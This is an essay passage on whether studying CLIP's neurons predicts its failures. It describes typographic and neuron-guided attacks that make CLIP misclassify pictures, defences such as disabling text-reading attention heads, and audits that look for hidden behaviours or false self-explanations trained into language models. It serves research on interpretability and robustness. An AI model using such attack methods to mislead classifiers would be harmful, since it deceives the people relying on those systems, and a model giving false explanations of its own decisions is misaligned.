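Researchers have learned which models a label can mislead mostly by testing the models' behaviour. If accounts of CLIP's internals add to this knowledge, they should have led to predictions that would have been hard to make from such tests alone. The 2021 neuron study implies at least one such prediction, though Goh and colleagues don't report testing it.

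### What a neuron for Philip and Philadelphia implies

The prediction comes from the conjoined neurons, such as the one that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Suppose that writing "Philip" on an apple raises this neuron's activation by $\Delta h$, and that its weights for the captions "a photo of Philadelphia" and "a photo of the Philippines" are $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its contributions to the two captions' scores then rise by $w_1\,\Delta h$ and $w_2\,\Delta h$. If both weights are positive, the neuron pushes CLIP towards both captions, even though the label names neither place. Other neurons will also react to the label, and some must help CLIP tell the two places apart, so the push may be too weak to change its answer.

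A forecaster who had never seen this neuron could have predicted from spelling alone that "Philip" would raise the score for the Philippines, because CLIP reads imprecisely and can confuse words that begin alike. When the Noevers wrote "beetle" on an apple, for instance, CLIP answered "bee". If the prediction held, it would therefore do little to support what Goh and colleagues say about the neuron.

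A better test would use pictures without writing, so that confusion between similar words in the image couldn't explain the results. Goh and colleagues suggest that a conjoined neuron generalises from each of its subjects separately. The angel neuron, for example, responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map. An unlabelled map of California should therefore raise CLIP's score for "a photo of an angel" more than one of Texas does. Similarly, a portrait of a film star should slightly raise its score for velociraptors.

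Spelling could still matter through the captions. CLIP's text encoder may give "angel" and "Los Angeles" similar vectors. If so, a map of California would score higher with both. A forecaster could check this by comparing the two vectors. To show that the neuron is responsible, a researcher would also have to hold its activation fixed, as in the test suggested for the finance neuron.

### Two meanings of one word

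The closest later work concerns captions that contain an ambiguous word. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 30,000 components on the last layer of a ViT-B/16 version of CLIP. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild each of a model's internal vectors from a few components in a large set, in the hope that each component will stand for one recognisable thing more often than a neuron does.

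For each component $j$, they estimated how much of an image's match with a caption depends on it:

$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Here $a_j$ is the component's activation and $y$ is the cosine similarity between the image and caption embeddings. They recorded the usual values of $R_j$ for pictures of each ImageNet class. Then they took pictures that scored highly for the class name but showed something else, and flagged any component whose $R_j$ was more than three standard deviations above its usual value. After reviewing the flagged components by hand, they listed 76 failures from words with several meanings (such as "crane", the bird or the machine), 78 from compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", 21 from text in the picture and 57 from other misleading cues.

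These are real mistakes, but the search started from pictures that CLIP had already scored too highly. The components helped sort and explain errors that were visible in the output. Someone without access to the components could have ranked the pictures by their score for "crane" and noticed the building sites, or found the word's other meaning in a dictionary. Dreyer and colleagues don't compare their method with such a search.

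They did test the failures they had found in one model on several other versions of CLIP, which is closer to a prediction. The same kinds of confusion persisted, though larger models did better. But the study doesn't test the claim about the Philip neuron, because the two kinds of crane share a word in the caption and may share nothing on the image side.

### From shared neurons to misleading pictures

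Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, came much closer to testing what shared neurons do. They worked mainly on OpenAI's ViT-B/32, a Vision Transformer whose neurons are in small networks between the attention layers. These neurons have almost no direct effect on the output, and switching one off reveals little because others carry the same information and compensate.

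The researchers therefore measured what each neuron contributes by way of the later attention heads. A Vision Transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a vector. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches and becomes the output. When a neuron fires at position $i$, it adds a fixed vector $w$ there, scaled by its activation $p_i$. Heads in later layers then copy some of this into the class token. The neuron's second-order effect on an image $I$ is the sum of everything that arrives by this route:

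$$\phi(I) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} p_i(I)\,a_i^{\ell,h}(I)\;P\,W^{\ell,h}\,w$$

The sum runs over the later layers $\ell$, their heads $h$ and the positions $i$. The attention weight $a_i^{\ell,h}$ sets how much position $i$ contributes to the class token through that head, $W^{\ell,h}$ is the transformation the head applies to the vectors it copies, and $P$ projects the result into the space that images and captions share.

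For any one neuron, this effect was significant for fewer than 2% of images, and a single direction in the shared space approximated it well. Captions have vectors in the same space, so Gandelsman and colleagues could describe each direction as a weighted sum of the vectors for up to 128 common English words. This described a neuron without anyone having to work out what its top images had in common. One neuron's main words included "yacht", "motorhome" and "cabriolet".

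If such a neuron helps CLIP to recognise cars, then a yacht in a picture might make CLIP classify the picture as a car. To build an attack from this, the researchers took two classes, such as dog and deer, and selected the 100 neurons whose directions aligned most closely with the difference between the two classes' captions. They scored every word by its weight in those neurons' descriptions, removed synonyms of the wrong class (here, deer), and gave the top 25 words to a language model. The model wrote descriptions of scenes that included these words and a dog but never mentioned a deer. An image generator turned ten of the descriptions into 100 pictures. The researchers then removed by hand any picture that showed a deer or lacked a dog.

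They compared this method with three others. The first used 100 random neurons. The second kept the procedure but measured each neuron's "indirect" effect, which is the overall effect of replacing its activation with an average. The third used no neurons, and gave the language model the words whose text vectors were most similar to the difference between the two captions. The table shows how many of the 100 pictures fooled CLIP when it had to choose between the two classes, averaged over three runs, with the standard deviation for the two most important methods.

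| Object shown | Wrong answer | Second-order effect | Indirect effect | Similar words, no neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | automobile | 5.3 ± 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.0 ± 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Dog | deer | 22.7 ± 0.5 | 6.3 | 3.3 ± 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Bird | frog | 8.0 ± 4.5 | 1.0 | 5.0 ± 2.9 | 0.3 |
| Ship | truck | 5.7 ± 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ship | automobile | 7.0 ± 4.5 | 0.0 | 1.3 ± 0.9 | 1.3 |

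This is the best evidence so far that studying CLIP's neurons can reveal mistakes that are hard to find otherwise. The researchers had fitted the neurons' directions and descriptions to ordinary ImageNet pictures, and they chose the words before anyone generated the misleading pictures. On average, 9.7 in 100 of these pictures misled CLIP, compared with 2.1 for the method that used only text vectors. For birds and frogs, the difference is too small to mean much with only three runs.

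The success rates are low, but the difference between the rates with and without neurons matters more here. A rate of 5% with neurons and 1% without would still show that the neurons carried useful information. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that the rates are low partly because their method treats neurons separately. A neuron that should fire for an object in the scene may stay inactive because another neuron is firing.

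The rival method was rather weak, though. It looked for words close in meaning to the wrong class, which aren't necessarily the words that mislead CLIP. A forecaster could instead have generated plain pictures of a few thousand common objects and recorded which ones scored unexpectedly well with the caption for deer. This would still count as a behavioural method under the rules in the first section, and it might have found the same objects. Nobody ran it, so we don't know how much of the neuron-based method's advantage would remain.

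Some of the successes may also have been typographic attacks. The instructions to the language model suggested showing a place such as Paris as a landmark or as a sign with its name. The study doesn't separate pictures with signs from the rest. The same problem probably affected the rival methods, but perhaps not equally, because each produced its own list of words.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

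Someone who knows only CLIP's inputs and outputs can predict how it will respond to a labelled apple, but not which part of the network to disable so that it ignores the label. *Dyslexify* predicts which part to disable in five transformer models from OpenCLIP, an open project that trains its own versions of CLIP.

The researchers first tried to find where information about the written word enters the class token. They trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, some to predict the pictured object and others to predict the written word. The object probes improved gradually across the layers. The word probes did badly in the early layers, improved sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% accuracy in every model. Most of the improvement came from the attention layers, so the researchers looked for the heads responsible.

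To find them, they added text at the bottom centre of 10,000 photographs that contained little writing. For each head, they measured how much of the class token's attention to the image went to the patches with text:

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

Here $A_t(x)$ is the attention to patch $t$ in photograph $x$. Most heads scored low, but a few in the second half of the network scored much higher.

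Because the text was always in the same place, a head that simply attends more to the bottom of the picture would also score highly. The researchers looked more closely at the top-scoring head in the smallest model and found that it attended more to the image when they had added text at random positions. It also attended unusually strongly to a group of ordinary ImageNet pictures, many of which contained watermarks or copyright notices. This is good evidence that this head responds to writing, but the researchers don't report the same check for the other heads.

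The researchers went down the ranking by score and chose a head only if disabling it improved accuracy on ImageNet-100 training pictures with wrong labels written on them. They stopped when accuracy on clean pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet-100 before and after disabling the chosen heads, along with results for a method that doesn't use CLIP's internals, in which a text detector finds the writing and a program blurs it.

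| Model | Heads off | Clean, before | Clean, heads off | Attacked, before | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 of 144 | 74.4 | 75.0 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 |
| ViT-L | 29 of 288 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 |
| ViT-H | 24 of 384 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 |
| ViT-G | 29 of 480 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 |
| ViT-bigG | 26 of 576 | 85.1 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 |

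Switching off a tenth of the heads or fewer recovered most of the accuracy that the labels had cost, and hardly affected clean pictures.

The improvement on ImageNet-100 is partly a result of fitting, since the researchers had kept only heads that produced it on similar pictures. On three sets of photographs of real handwritten labels, which are a harder test, accuracy rose by between 9 and 31 points in all five models. The paper reports no control that ignores the attention score and picks heads by trial and error alone. If that worked equally well, the score would only have saved time.

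The interpretation is better supported by a result that was not used to choose the heads. The researchers expected that if the heads carry writing into the output, CLIP would read worse without them, and its reading scores did fall, by the 8 to 30 points mentioned earlier. A defence that only strengthened CLIP's recognition of objects would not have lowered those scores.

In a further experiment, the researchers left the chosen heads on but varied how much of their attention went to the image. The more attention went to the image, the more labels influenced the answer. This makes it unlikely that the first result was a side effect of damaging the network, because damage wouldn't explain why increasing that attention strengthens the attack.

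Blurring the text was a better defence than disabling attention heads in all five models, by 2 to 11 points. On ViT-L, Azuma and Matsui's learned prefix, which also requires no knowledge of the image encoder's units, did worse than disabling heads on two of the three sets of real labels (62.2% against 71.0%, and 71.8% against 76.4%) but much better on the third (82.8% against 60.6%). So studying the attention heads didn't produce the strongest defence. But neither alternative can be used to predict what will happen when someone disables a given head, so neither can replace the account of the heads as an explanation.

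That account also suggests that the defence may not stop written labels from misleading LLaVA and similar systems. These systems use the image patches, but the researchers disabled the heads only where they write to the class token and left the patches unchanged. The paper acknowledges this limitation but doesn't test it, so this prediction would be a good one to check.

The *Dyslexify* results concern attention heads in transformer models, so they don't confirm the 2021 study's claims about neurons. They support only the general idea that one can find a part of CLIP that carries information about written words.

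### Suppressing text features

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tried a similar defence using the components, called features, of a sparse autoencoder. They trained one with 49,152 features on ViT-B/32 and compared each feature's average activation on ordinary ImageNet-100 pictures with its average on the same pictures with a wrong word added. They selected the features whose average rose by more than a set amount when the word was added, and any others that pointed in a similar direction. They set these 495 features, about 1% of the total, to zero, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.7 points.

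They predicted that features found with computer-generated text would also matter for labels in real photographs. After choosing the two cut-offs on a validation set, they tested the method alongside the learned prefix on three collections of such photographs.

| Method | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Learned prefix | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
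| Text features off | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |

The figures are the share of correct answers. The prediction held up, most clearly on the third collection, where accuracy rose from 54% to 79%. Joseph and colleagues say that their method beats the previous best on PAINT, but that collection has only 110 photographs, so a lead of 0.01 is about one photograph. On the other two collections, the prefix alone did slightly better.

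It is debatable whether this method involves interpretation. The researchers found text in images that activate some of the features, but they selected features only by a difference between two averages, which would have worked even if nobody had known what any feature meant. For two other tasks, with photographs of celebrities and birds, they also switched off random features and found almost no effect. They report no such control for the written labels, though removing random features seems unlikely to raise accuracy by 25 points.

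Combining the two defences gave 88% accuracy on the third collection, compared with 83% for the prefix alone, or about nine more correct answers across 180 photographs. The prefix changes only the captions and the other method changes only the image encoder, so using the internals seems to have helped correct some labels that better captions could not.

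## What a prediction must look like to confirm an interpretation

A successful attack may support a claim about a part of CLIP, for instance that the finance neuron responds to signs of money and pushes the model towards "piggy bank". It may also support a quite different claim about research methods, namely that studying neurons reveals things about CLIP that easier methods would miss.

If a forecaster who had never seen the neurons would have expected the attack, this counts directly against the claim about the method. It doesn't show that the claim about the neuron is false, because a neuron can do what Goh and colleagues say even if everyone could guess the consequences. Conversely, looking at the finance neuron may have given the researchers the idea of writing "$$$", while other neurons caused most of the change in CLIP's answer. In that case, the method would have helped them find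 a good attack text even though their account of the neuron was wrong.

### How much a success is worth

The Bayes factor measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over a rival:

$$B = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{interpretation})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{rival})}$$

The odds on the interpretation after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by $B$. Suppose the interpretation is that CLIP has neurons linking written words and symbols with the things they stand for, and the rival is that CLIP only matches written words with the same words in captions. Lemesle and colleagues' conclusion is close to this rival. The table compares two predictions for someone who initially thinks the two hypotheses are equally likely. All the probabilities are invented.

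| Prediction | Chance under the interpretation | Chance under the rival | Belief in the interpretation after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some written labels will mislead CLIP | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| "$$$" will yield "piggy bank" in over 30% of images | 0.5 | 0.05 | 91% | 34% |

The Bayes factor for a success is about 1.1 for the vague prediction and 10 for the specific one. A failure would have roughly halved the odds that the interpretation is right in both cases. The vague prediction is tempting because it is much more likely to succeed, but its success barely raises those odds.

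The 30% threshold is a little unfair, because it was chosen knowing that "$$$" worked on 36.4% of the images. A prediction of "over 60%" would have been wrong, and "over 5%" would have been less risky. A factor of 10 is right only if somebody named the threshold before the test.

### What the rival is allowed to know

I chose 0.05 for a rival forecaster who knew little about CLIP. One who knew more, still without looking at any neurons, would have given "$$$" a higher probability. In the next table, the interpretation's probability stays at 0.5, and the other numbers are again invented.

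| What the forecaster knows | Chance given to "$$$" | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP reads words and matches them with class names | 0.05 | 10 |
| Captions also teach CLIP which symbols go with which topics | 0.20 | 2.5 |
| A picture of "$$$" lies close to the caption for piggy bank | 0.45 | 1.1 |

The last row supposes that the forecaster compared the output vectors and that piggy bank ranked near the top. If it had ranked low, the forecaster might have given the attack a 0.02 chance of working, and its success would have favoured the interpretation by a factor of 25. So nobody can tell how impressive the finance example was without making that comparison, which would take an afternoon.

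To test the claim about the method, we should compare its prediction with the best forecast from methods that take less work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a similar standard that Alan Musgrave proposed for science in general. He counted a prediction as novel if it didn't follow from the best available rival theory.

The claim about the finance neuron, number 1330, has to be compared with a different rival hypothesis, that CLIP connects dollar signs with piggy banks through other neurons. Both hypotheses give the attack the same chance of success, so the Bayes factor is 1, however much the result surprised people in 2021. A researcher could distinguish them by holding the finance neuron at its value for the clean picture during the attack. Suppose the attack's success rate would then have a 0.6 chance of falling by more than half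 if the interpretation is right, and a 0.05 chance if other neurons make the connection. Such a fall would favour the interpretation by a factor of 12.

### Whether it matters which came first

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when someone built the theory to fit it. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar". This matters here because it is unclear from the record whether researchers got the idea for the attack from the neurons or used the neurons to explain it afterwards.

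One argument for prediction comes from Patrick Maher. In his example, one person hears the results of 99 coin tosses, repeats them, and adds that the next toss will be heads. Another person calls all 99 tosses correctly in advance and also says the next will be heads. Most people would trust the second person more, because someone who can call 99 tosses correctly probably has a reliable method. The probability of doing it by luck is only $(1/2)^{99}$.

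Alec Radford proposed the attack before Chelsea Voss confirmed it, which by this reasoning is evidence that he had a good way of finding weaknesses in CLIP. But it is only one success, and a fairly likely one if knowing that CLIP could read was enough to expect the attack to work. We also can't tell from it whether his method involved neurons.

In *The Paradox of Predictivism*, Barnes describes a self-described psychic who makes many precise predictions about a stranger's future. They all come true, and even clairvoyance starts to look credible. On his account, a theory's support depends on the evidence on which someone endorsed it, and a successful prediction supports the background beliefs that led them to do so. If Radford expected the attack to work because CLIP could read, its success supports that belief and adds no support for the interpretation of its neurons. Barnes also treats endorsement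 as a matter of degree, and calling the attack a "promising research direction" is a much weaker endorsement than betting that it would work.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited*, John Worrall denies that it matters whether the theory or the evidence came first, and argues that Maher found no scientifically significant way in which it does. He asks instead whether scientists needed the evidence to construct the theory. Many theories have a core that leaves some value open. The wave theory of light, for example, doesn't specify the wavelength of light from a sodium lamp, but physicists can work it out from the light and dark fringes in an experiment. Those fringes then support the completed theory only if there is independent evidence for its core. A result that nobody needed to fill such a gap is use-novel, and it supports the theory even without independent evidence for the core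 and even if everyone already knew the result.

For example, the word "meow" suggests no particular breed, so an account of a cat neuron in CLIP doesn't specify one. The attack's success was use-novel if the researchers took "Siamese cat" from the neuron's weights, but it gives the account much weaker support if they took the breed from the results. For Worrall, it matters only whether anyone needed Voss's result to write the explanation, not whether she ran the test first.

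The evidence about the finance neuron is also of both kinds. Goh and colleagues used the neuron's response to "$$$" to describe it, so that response can't test the description independently. To write that description, they didn't need to know how dollar signs affect CLIP's classification of a poodle photo, so that result was use-novel.

### Neuron labels that fit too well

Hitchcock and Sober, in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that fitting a theory to known data is a fault only when the method does nothing to prevent overfitting, in which a theory matches accidents in the data as well as the real pattern. In their example, Penny Predictor proposes a theory from part of the data and then predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator sees all the data before proposing hers. If we know both theories and can compare their merits directly, it doesn't matter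 how much data each of them saw beforehand. But if we don't know how they built their theories, Penny's successful prediction is a reason to think that hers isn't overfitted.

Their measure of merit is an estimate of how well a model will predict new data:

$$\log P(\text{data} \mid L(M)) - k$$

Here $L(M)$ is the version of model $M$ that fits the data best, and $k$ is the number of adjustable values in $M$. Each extra value must improve the fit enough to justify including it.

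People describing a neuron face a similar temptation. They can always cover its top images by adding another clause, such as "waste containers, and also necklaces". That description may be correct, since some of CLIP's neurons do respond to unrelated things, but each added clause makes it easier to fit whatever images came up. New images or an attack can then show whether the extra clause was worth adding. The 2021 study doesn't report how many texts its authors tried, so outsiders are in the kind of situation where Hitchcock and Sober think it would help to know whether the description or the result came first.

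### Tests that could have exposed an error

Deborah Mayo asks whether a test was severe, meaning that a false hypothesis would probably have failed it. Hypotheses that make successful novel predictions have often passed severe tests, but Mayo (1996), in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, argues that novelty and severity don't always go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells her example of a teacher who computes a class's average exam score from the students' results. The teacher's claim about the average comes entirely from those results, but a false claim wouldn't fit them. Mayo (2014) makes the general point that building a hypothesis to fit some data doesn't automatically make the test a weak one.

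Researchers use a CLIP neuron's activations to rank the words that excite it most. The activations are strong evidence for that ranking, but weaker evidence for a claim about the neuron's part in CLIP's answers.

Mayo also discusses a study that looked for links between many childhood experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, and many later traits, such as nail biting. With so many pairs, some strong correlations were likely to appear by chance. The brute-force search through ImageNet's class names also kept only the names that succeeded. It therefore didn't severely test the claim that class names usually work, since it would have produced a list of successes even if most names had failed. This selection doesn't undermine the narrower claim that "shark" misleads CLIP, which passed a severe test on 1,000 images.

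Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo used one definition of severity for cases like the exam average and another for cases like the childhood study. Mayo (2008) replied that both definitions express the same idea. A deeper disagreement is over whether a method's chance of error should still matter once the results are known. Mayo (2025) traces much of the long dispute between Bayesian and frequentist statisticians to this question. Critics of severity appeal to the likelihood principle, according to which only the probability of the observed data under each hypothesis matters.

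For attack texts, the two sides could agree in practice if researchers reported everything they tried. Suppose that a text taken from a neuron has a 0.5 chance of working under the interpretation and 0.05 under the rival, and that the outcomes are independent. If the team tried four texts and three worked, the Bayes factor is

$$\left(\frac{0.5}{0.05}\right)^{3}\left(\frac{0.5}{0.95}\right) \approx 526$$

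If they tried 20 and three worked, there are 17 failures instead of one, and the factor falls to about 0.02, which means the results count against the interpretation by a factor of about 55. If only the three successes are published, readers can't tell whether the full results strongly support the interpretation or seriously undermine it.

### Old evidence and the credit for finding it

Anyone who assesses the attack today already knows that it worked. In 1980 Clark Glymour argued that known evidence is a serious problem for the Bayesian approach. Evidence $e$ supports a hypothesis $h$ if $P(h \mid e) > P(h)$, but if we are certain of $e$, then $P(e) = 1$ and $P(h \mid e) = P(h)$, so old evidence could never support anything. The objection also applies to CLIP's ability to read, since that is already known too.

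Garber developed one answer, which is that people can learn that a hypothesis implies evidence they already have. Someone who knew about the poodle but had never seen the finance neuron's weight could learn that the neuron would help to explain the mistake. Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that this kind of answer can't solve the problem and that ordinary Bayesian reasoning can. His solution, first proposed in the 1980s, is to use the probabilities of somebody who doesn't know the result.

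The invented probabilities in this section are of that sort. Howson's solution makes them legitimate, but it doesn't help anyone choose them honestly, and hindsight bias pushes them all upwards. This bias matters most for the probability under the rival interpretation. If that probability was really 0.05 for "$$$" and hindsight raises it to 0.25, the Bayes factor drops from 10 to 2.

Many philosophers also distinguish how people discover a hypothesis from what justifies it. Critics of use-novelty object that it confuses the two, because it makes a theory's support depend on what its author had in mind. Worrall largely avoids this objection by asking what the theory needed, and Barnes largely avoids it by asking what somebody's endorsement was based on.

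When the tests and all their results are public, Worrall, and Hitchcock and Sober, have good reason to ignore whether a prediction came before the result. Not all of the CLIP study's tests and results are public, so a dated record that someone chose "meow" and "Siamese cat" before any test would still be informative.

### Making a claim about a neuron falsifiable

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued a few months before CLIP's release that interpretability researchers relied too much on intuition. They were especially suspicious of claims about single neurons. A striking picture of what activates a neuron can lead people to assume that the picture represents the neuron's behaviour, that the neuron has a well-defined function, and that the network works the same way as the neuron.

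Leavitt and Morcos give the example of a neuron that tracks sentiment in a language model, which Radford and colleagues had reported in 2017. When other researchers disabled it, the network still detected sentiment almost as well. Leavitt and Morcos also cite their own experiments, in which networks trained to have fewer neurons that respond selectively to one class performed about as well, and sometimes better. These results are a good reason not to infer a neuron's importance from how selectively it responds, though they don't show that CLIP's multimodal neurons are unimportant.

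Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a model's decision. But some methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers replaced the model's trained weights with random ones. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all, also produced similar maps. Word association could likewise predict CLIP's attack texts without using the model.

Leavitt and Morcos show how to improve a hypothesis. They start with "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of a network's function, which is too vague for any result to refute. They refine it into one that predicts how much accuracy will fall when someone disables particular neurons, and that includes a competing explanation. The same steps for the finance neuron might be as follows.

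| Strength | Claim |
|---|---|
| Very weak | Multimodal neurons are the basis of CLIP's understanding |
| Weak | If CLIP links money with piggy banks, some neuron will respond to both |
| Average | Disabling the finance neuron will make "$$$" work less often |
| Strong | Disabling it will weaken money-related attack texts in proportion to how strongly they excite it, and by more than disabling a combination of other neurons |

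The 2021 study established a good deal at the second level, and its attack on the poodle suggests the third but doesn't test it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets out much the same requirements: a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects, and clear criteria for success and failure.

The arguments about confirmation imply that, to strongly support an interpretation of CLIP, a prediction must also meet these conditions.

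1. It specifies the attack text, the target class, the images and the range of success rates that would count as a success.
2. The researchers publish it before running the test.
3. The best forecast from CLIP's behaviour gives it a low probability.
4. The researchers report every text they tried, including those that failed.
5. They intervene on the neuron they named and compare the effect with that of other neurons.

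The claim about the method requires the third condition. The claim about the neuron does not need it if the fifth condition holds, because an intervention may have a surprising result even when the attack surprised no one.

Publishing a prediction in advance is only a partial safeguard. Rubin (2025) describes two cases in which preregistration doesn't help others judge how severe a test was. Dellsén (2021), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, argues that scientists who have made a public prediction have more reason to manipulate or invent the data. Tests with written labels carry a milder version of this risk, because the person running them can choose the font, size and position of the words. Somebody with no stake in the prediction should make those choices.

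### What internals add for language models

Several recent experiments with language models have compared predictions made with and without access to the models' internals. They usually involve text rather than images, but the predictions made without access provide the kind of baseline that the CLIP study lacked.

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. Each case, such as a car someone might buy, had ten features, and the rule used between one and four of them. Some models also learned to state their rule truthfully, others learned to give a confident but false explanation, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with one extra source of information, and predicted the other 90. The table shows the percentage it got right.

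| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| None, but the rule's general form is known | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

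Relevance patching estimates how much each feature of the case contributed to the decision. It helped in all three settings, but where the models' explanations of their own decisions were truthful, asking for those explanations worked better. Sparse autoencoder features and circuit tracing, a method for mapping the steps of a computation, gave no reliable benefit.

The last row shows the results of a simple program that used no internal information. It was built with the knowledge that the rules were decision trees, and it took a vote among trees that fitted the ten decisions. It came close to relevance patching, and practically equalled it when the explanations were false. Every figure is uncertain by about two points. Knowing what kind of rule to look for therefore provided a large part of the benefit of access to the internals. A forecaster who knew that CLIP had learned from captions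 had a similar advantage.

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on what internal information can add. Let $D$ be the observed decisions, $V$ any explanation from the model, $W$ the output of an interpretability tool, and $Y$ the model's decision on a new case $X$. If $\mathrm{Acc}$ is the accuracy of the best possible forecaster, then

$$\mathrm{Acc}(D,V,W) - \mathrm{Acc}(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

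The term $I$ measures how much information about the decision the tool's output adds to what the other information provides. If it is zero, the tool can't improve the best possible forecast. But people don't make the best possible forecasts, so a tool might still help them. CLIP's output vectors may contain every association that its neurons do, and a person might still notice the useful ones only by looking at the neurons.

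Their analysis of why some tools failed also applies to CLIP. For the logit lens, which failed, 47% of the variation in scores was explained by which feature was being scored, and only another 2% by whether that feature was part of the rule. For relevance patching, which helped, the figures were 3% and 56%. Relevance patching showed what the decision depended on, while the logit lens showed mainly what the model was representing, as does a list of the words that excite a CLIP neuron.

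Planted rules may differ from what models learn in ordinary training. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) therefore looked for strange behaviour in models' answers to real users. In one case, a model misread a short piece of code and gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the code's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

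They collected many such experiments and had another model predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, either from the conversation alone or with an interpretability tool as well. None of three tools that read the model's internal activations improved the predictions. The tools' output usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behaviour, but one tool's output explicitly described the first as causing the second in only 0.6% of the cases where it did cause it.

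The predictor could read the activations but not alter them, since altering them would have come close to running the experiment. The result is therefore not evidence against methods that switch off neurons. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the same kinds of tool had clearly helped in earlier "auditing games", including one by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025. In these games, investigators had to find a behaviour that researchers had trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues think such training leaves unusual traces that are easy to spot.

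Evidence from auditing games is mixed. In *AuditBench* (2026), the best tools for finding hidden behaviour used only the models' inputs and outputs. Tools that used the models' internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for models trained in one way, but made little difference for models trained in another.

An appendix by Karvonen and colleagues comes closest to the question about CLIP. It examines a defence often made of interpretability tools, that they are good for suggesting hypotheses even if other methods have to confirm them. The researchers took four published cases in which a tool had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because someone had translated the questions in its training data but not the answers. A language model could guess all four causes from a description of the behaviour alone. However,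 the people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have unintentionally given hints. The language model also started from behaviour that somebody had already noticed, whereas in January 2021 nobody outside OpenAI is known to have noticed that labels could fool CLIP.

### A fair test of attack texts

A similar experiment on CLIP could compare neurons with sources of attack texts that take less work to use. The researchers would choose a version of CLIP and 40 ImageNet classes at random, leaving out classes used in published attacks. For each class, they would collect one text from each of four sources before writing on any pictures.

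One text would come from a team that studies the neurons, using their top images, their top words and their weights for the class. Another would be the most common answer when 50 people who have never heard of the attack say what word the class brings to mind. The class name would be a third. For the fourth, a program would rank several thousand words $u$ for each class $c$ by

$$s(u,c) = \cos\big(f(r_u) - \bar f,\; g(t_c) - \bar g\big)$$

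where $r_u$ is a plain picture of the word, $t_c$ is the caption for the class, and $\bar f$ and $\bar g$ are the averages over all the word pictures and all the captions. Subtracting the averages removes what all pictures of words, or all captions, have in common. Only the third source may use the class name, which shows how easy each class is to reach.

The researchers would publish all 160 texts. Somebody outside the teams would then write each one on the same 1,000 pictures, in the same font and positions, and report every success rate. Comparing the sources within each class prevents a team from looking good just because its classes were easy. If the neuron team's texts succeed more often than those from the output vectors for most classes, studying neurons helps people find attacks. Each team should also record its hours, since the claim is about what faster methods miss.

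This comparison rewards finding strong texts, so a second stage would measure the separate skill of predicting which texts will work. Before the pictures are tested, two forecasters would receive the 160 texts in random order, without their sources. For each text, they would estimate the probability that it succeeds on more than 30% of the pictures. Both could use CLIP's output vectors, but only one could look at the neurons, so any difference in accuracy would measure what the neurons add. The following results for the class "violin" are invented.

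| Attack text | Source | Forecast with neurons | Forecast without neurons | Success rate | Over 30%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vivaldi | neurons | 0.7 | 0.4 | 34% | yes |
| music | word association | 0.2 | 0.3 | 12% | no |
| violin | class name | 0.9 | 0.9 | 58% | yes |
| quartet | output vectors | 0.4 | 0.6 | 27% | no |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better. The forecaster with access to the neurons scores

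$$\frac{(0.7-1)^2 + (0.2-0)^2 + (0.9-1)^2 + (0.4-0)^2}{4} = 0.075$$

The other scores 0.205, and anyone who always said 0.5 would score 0.25.

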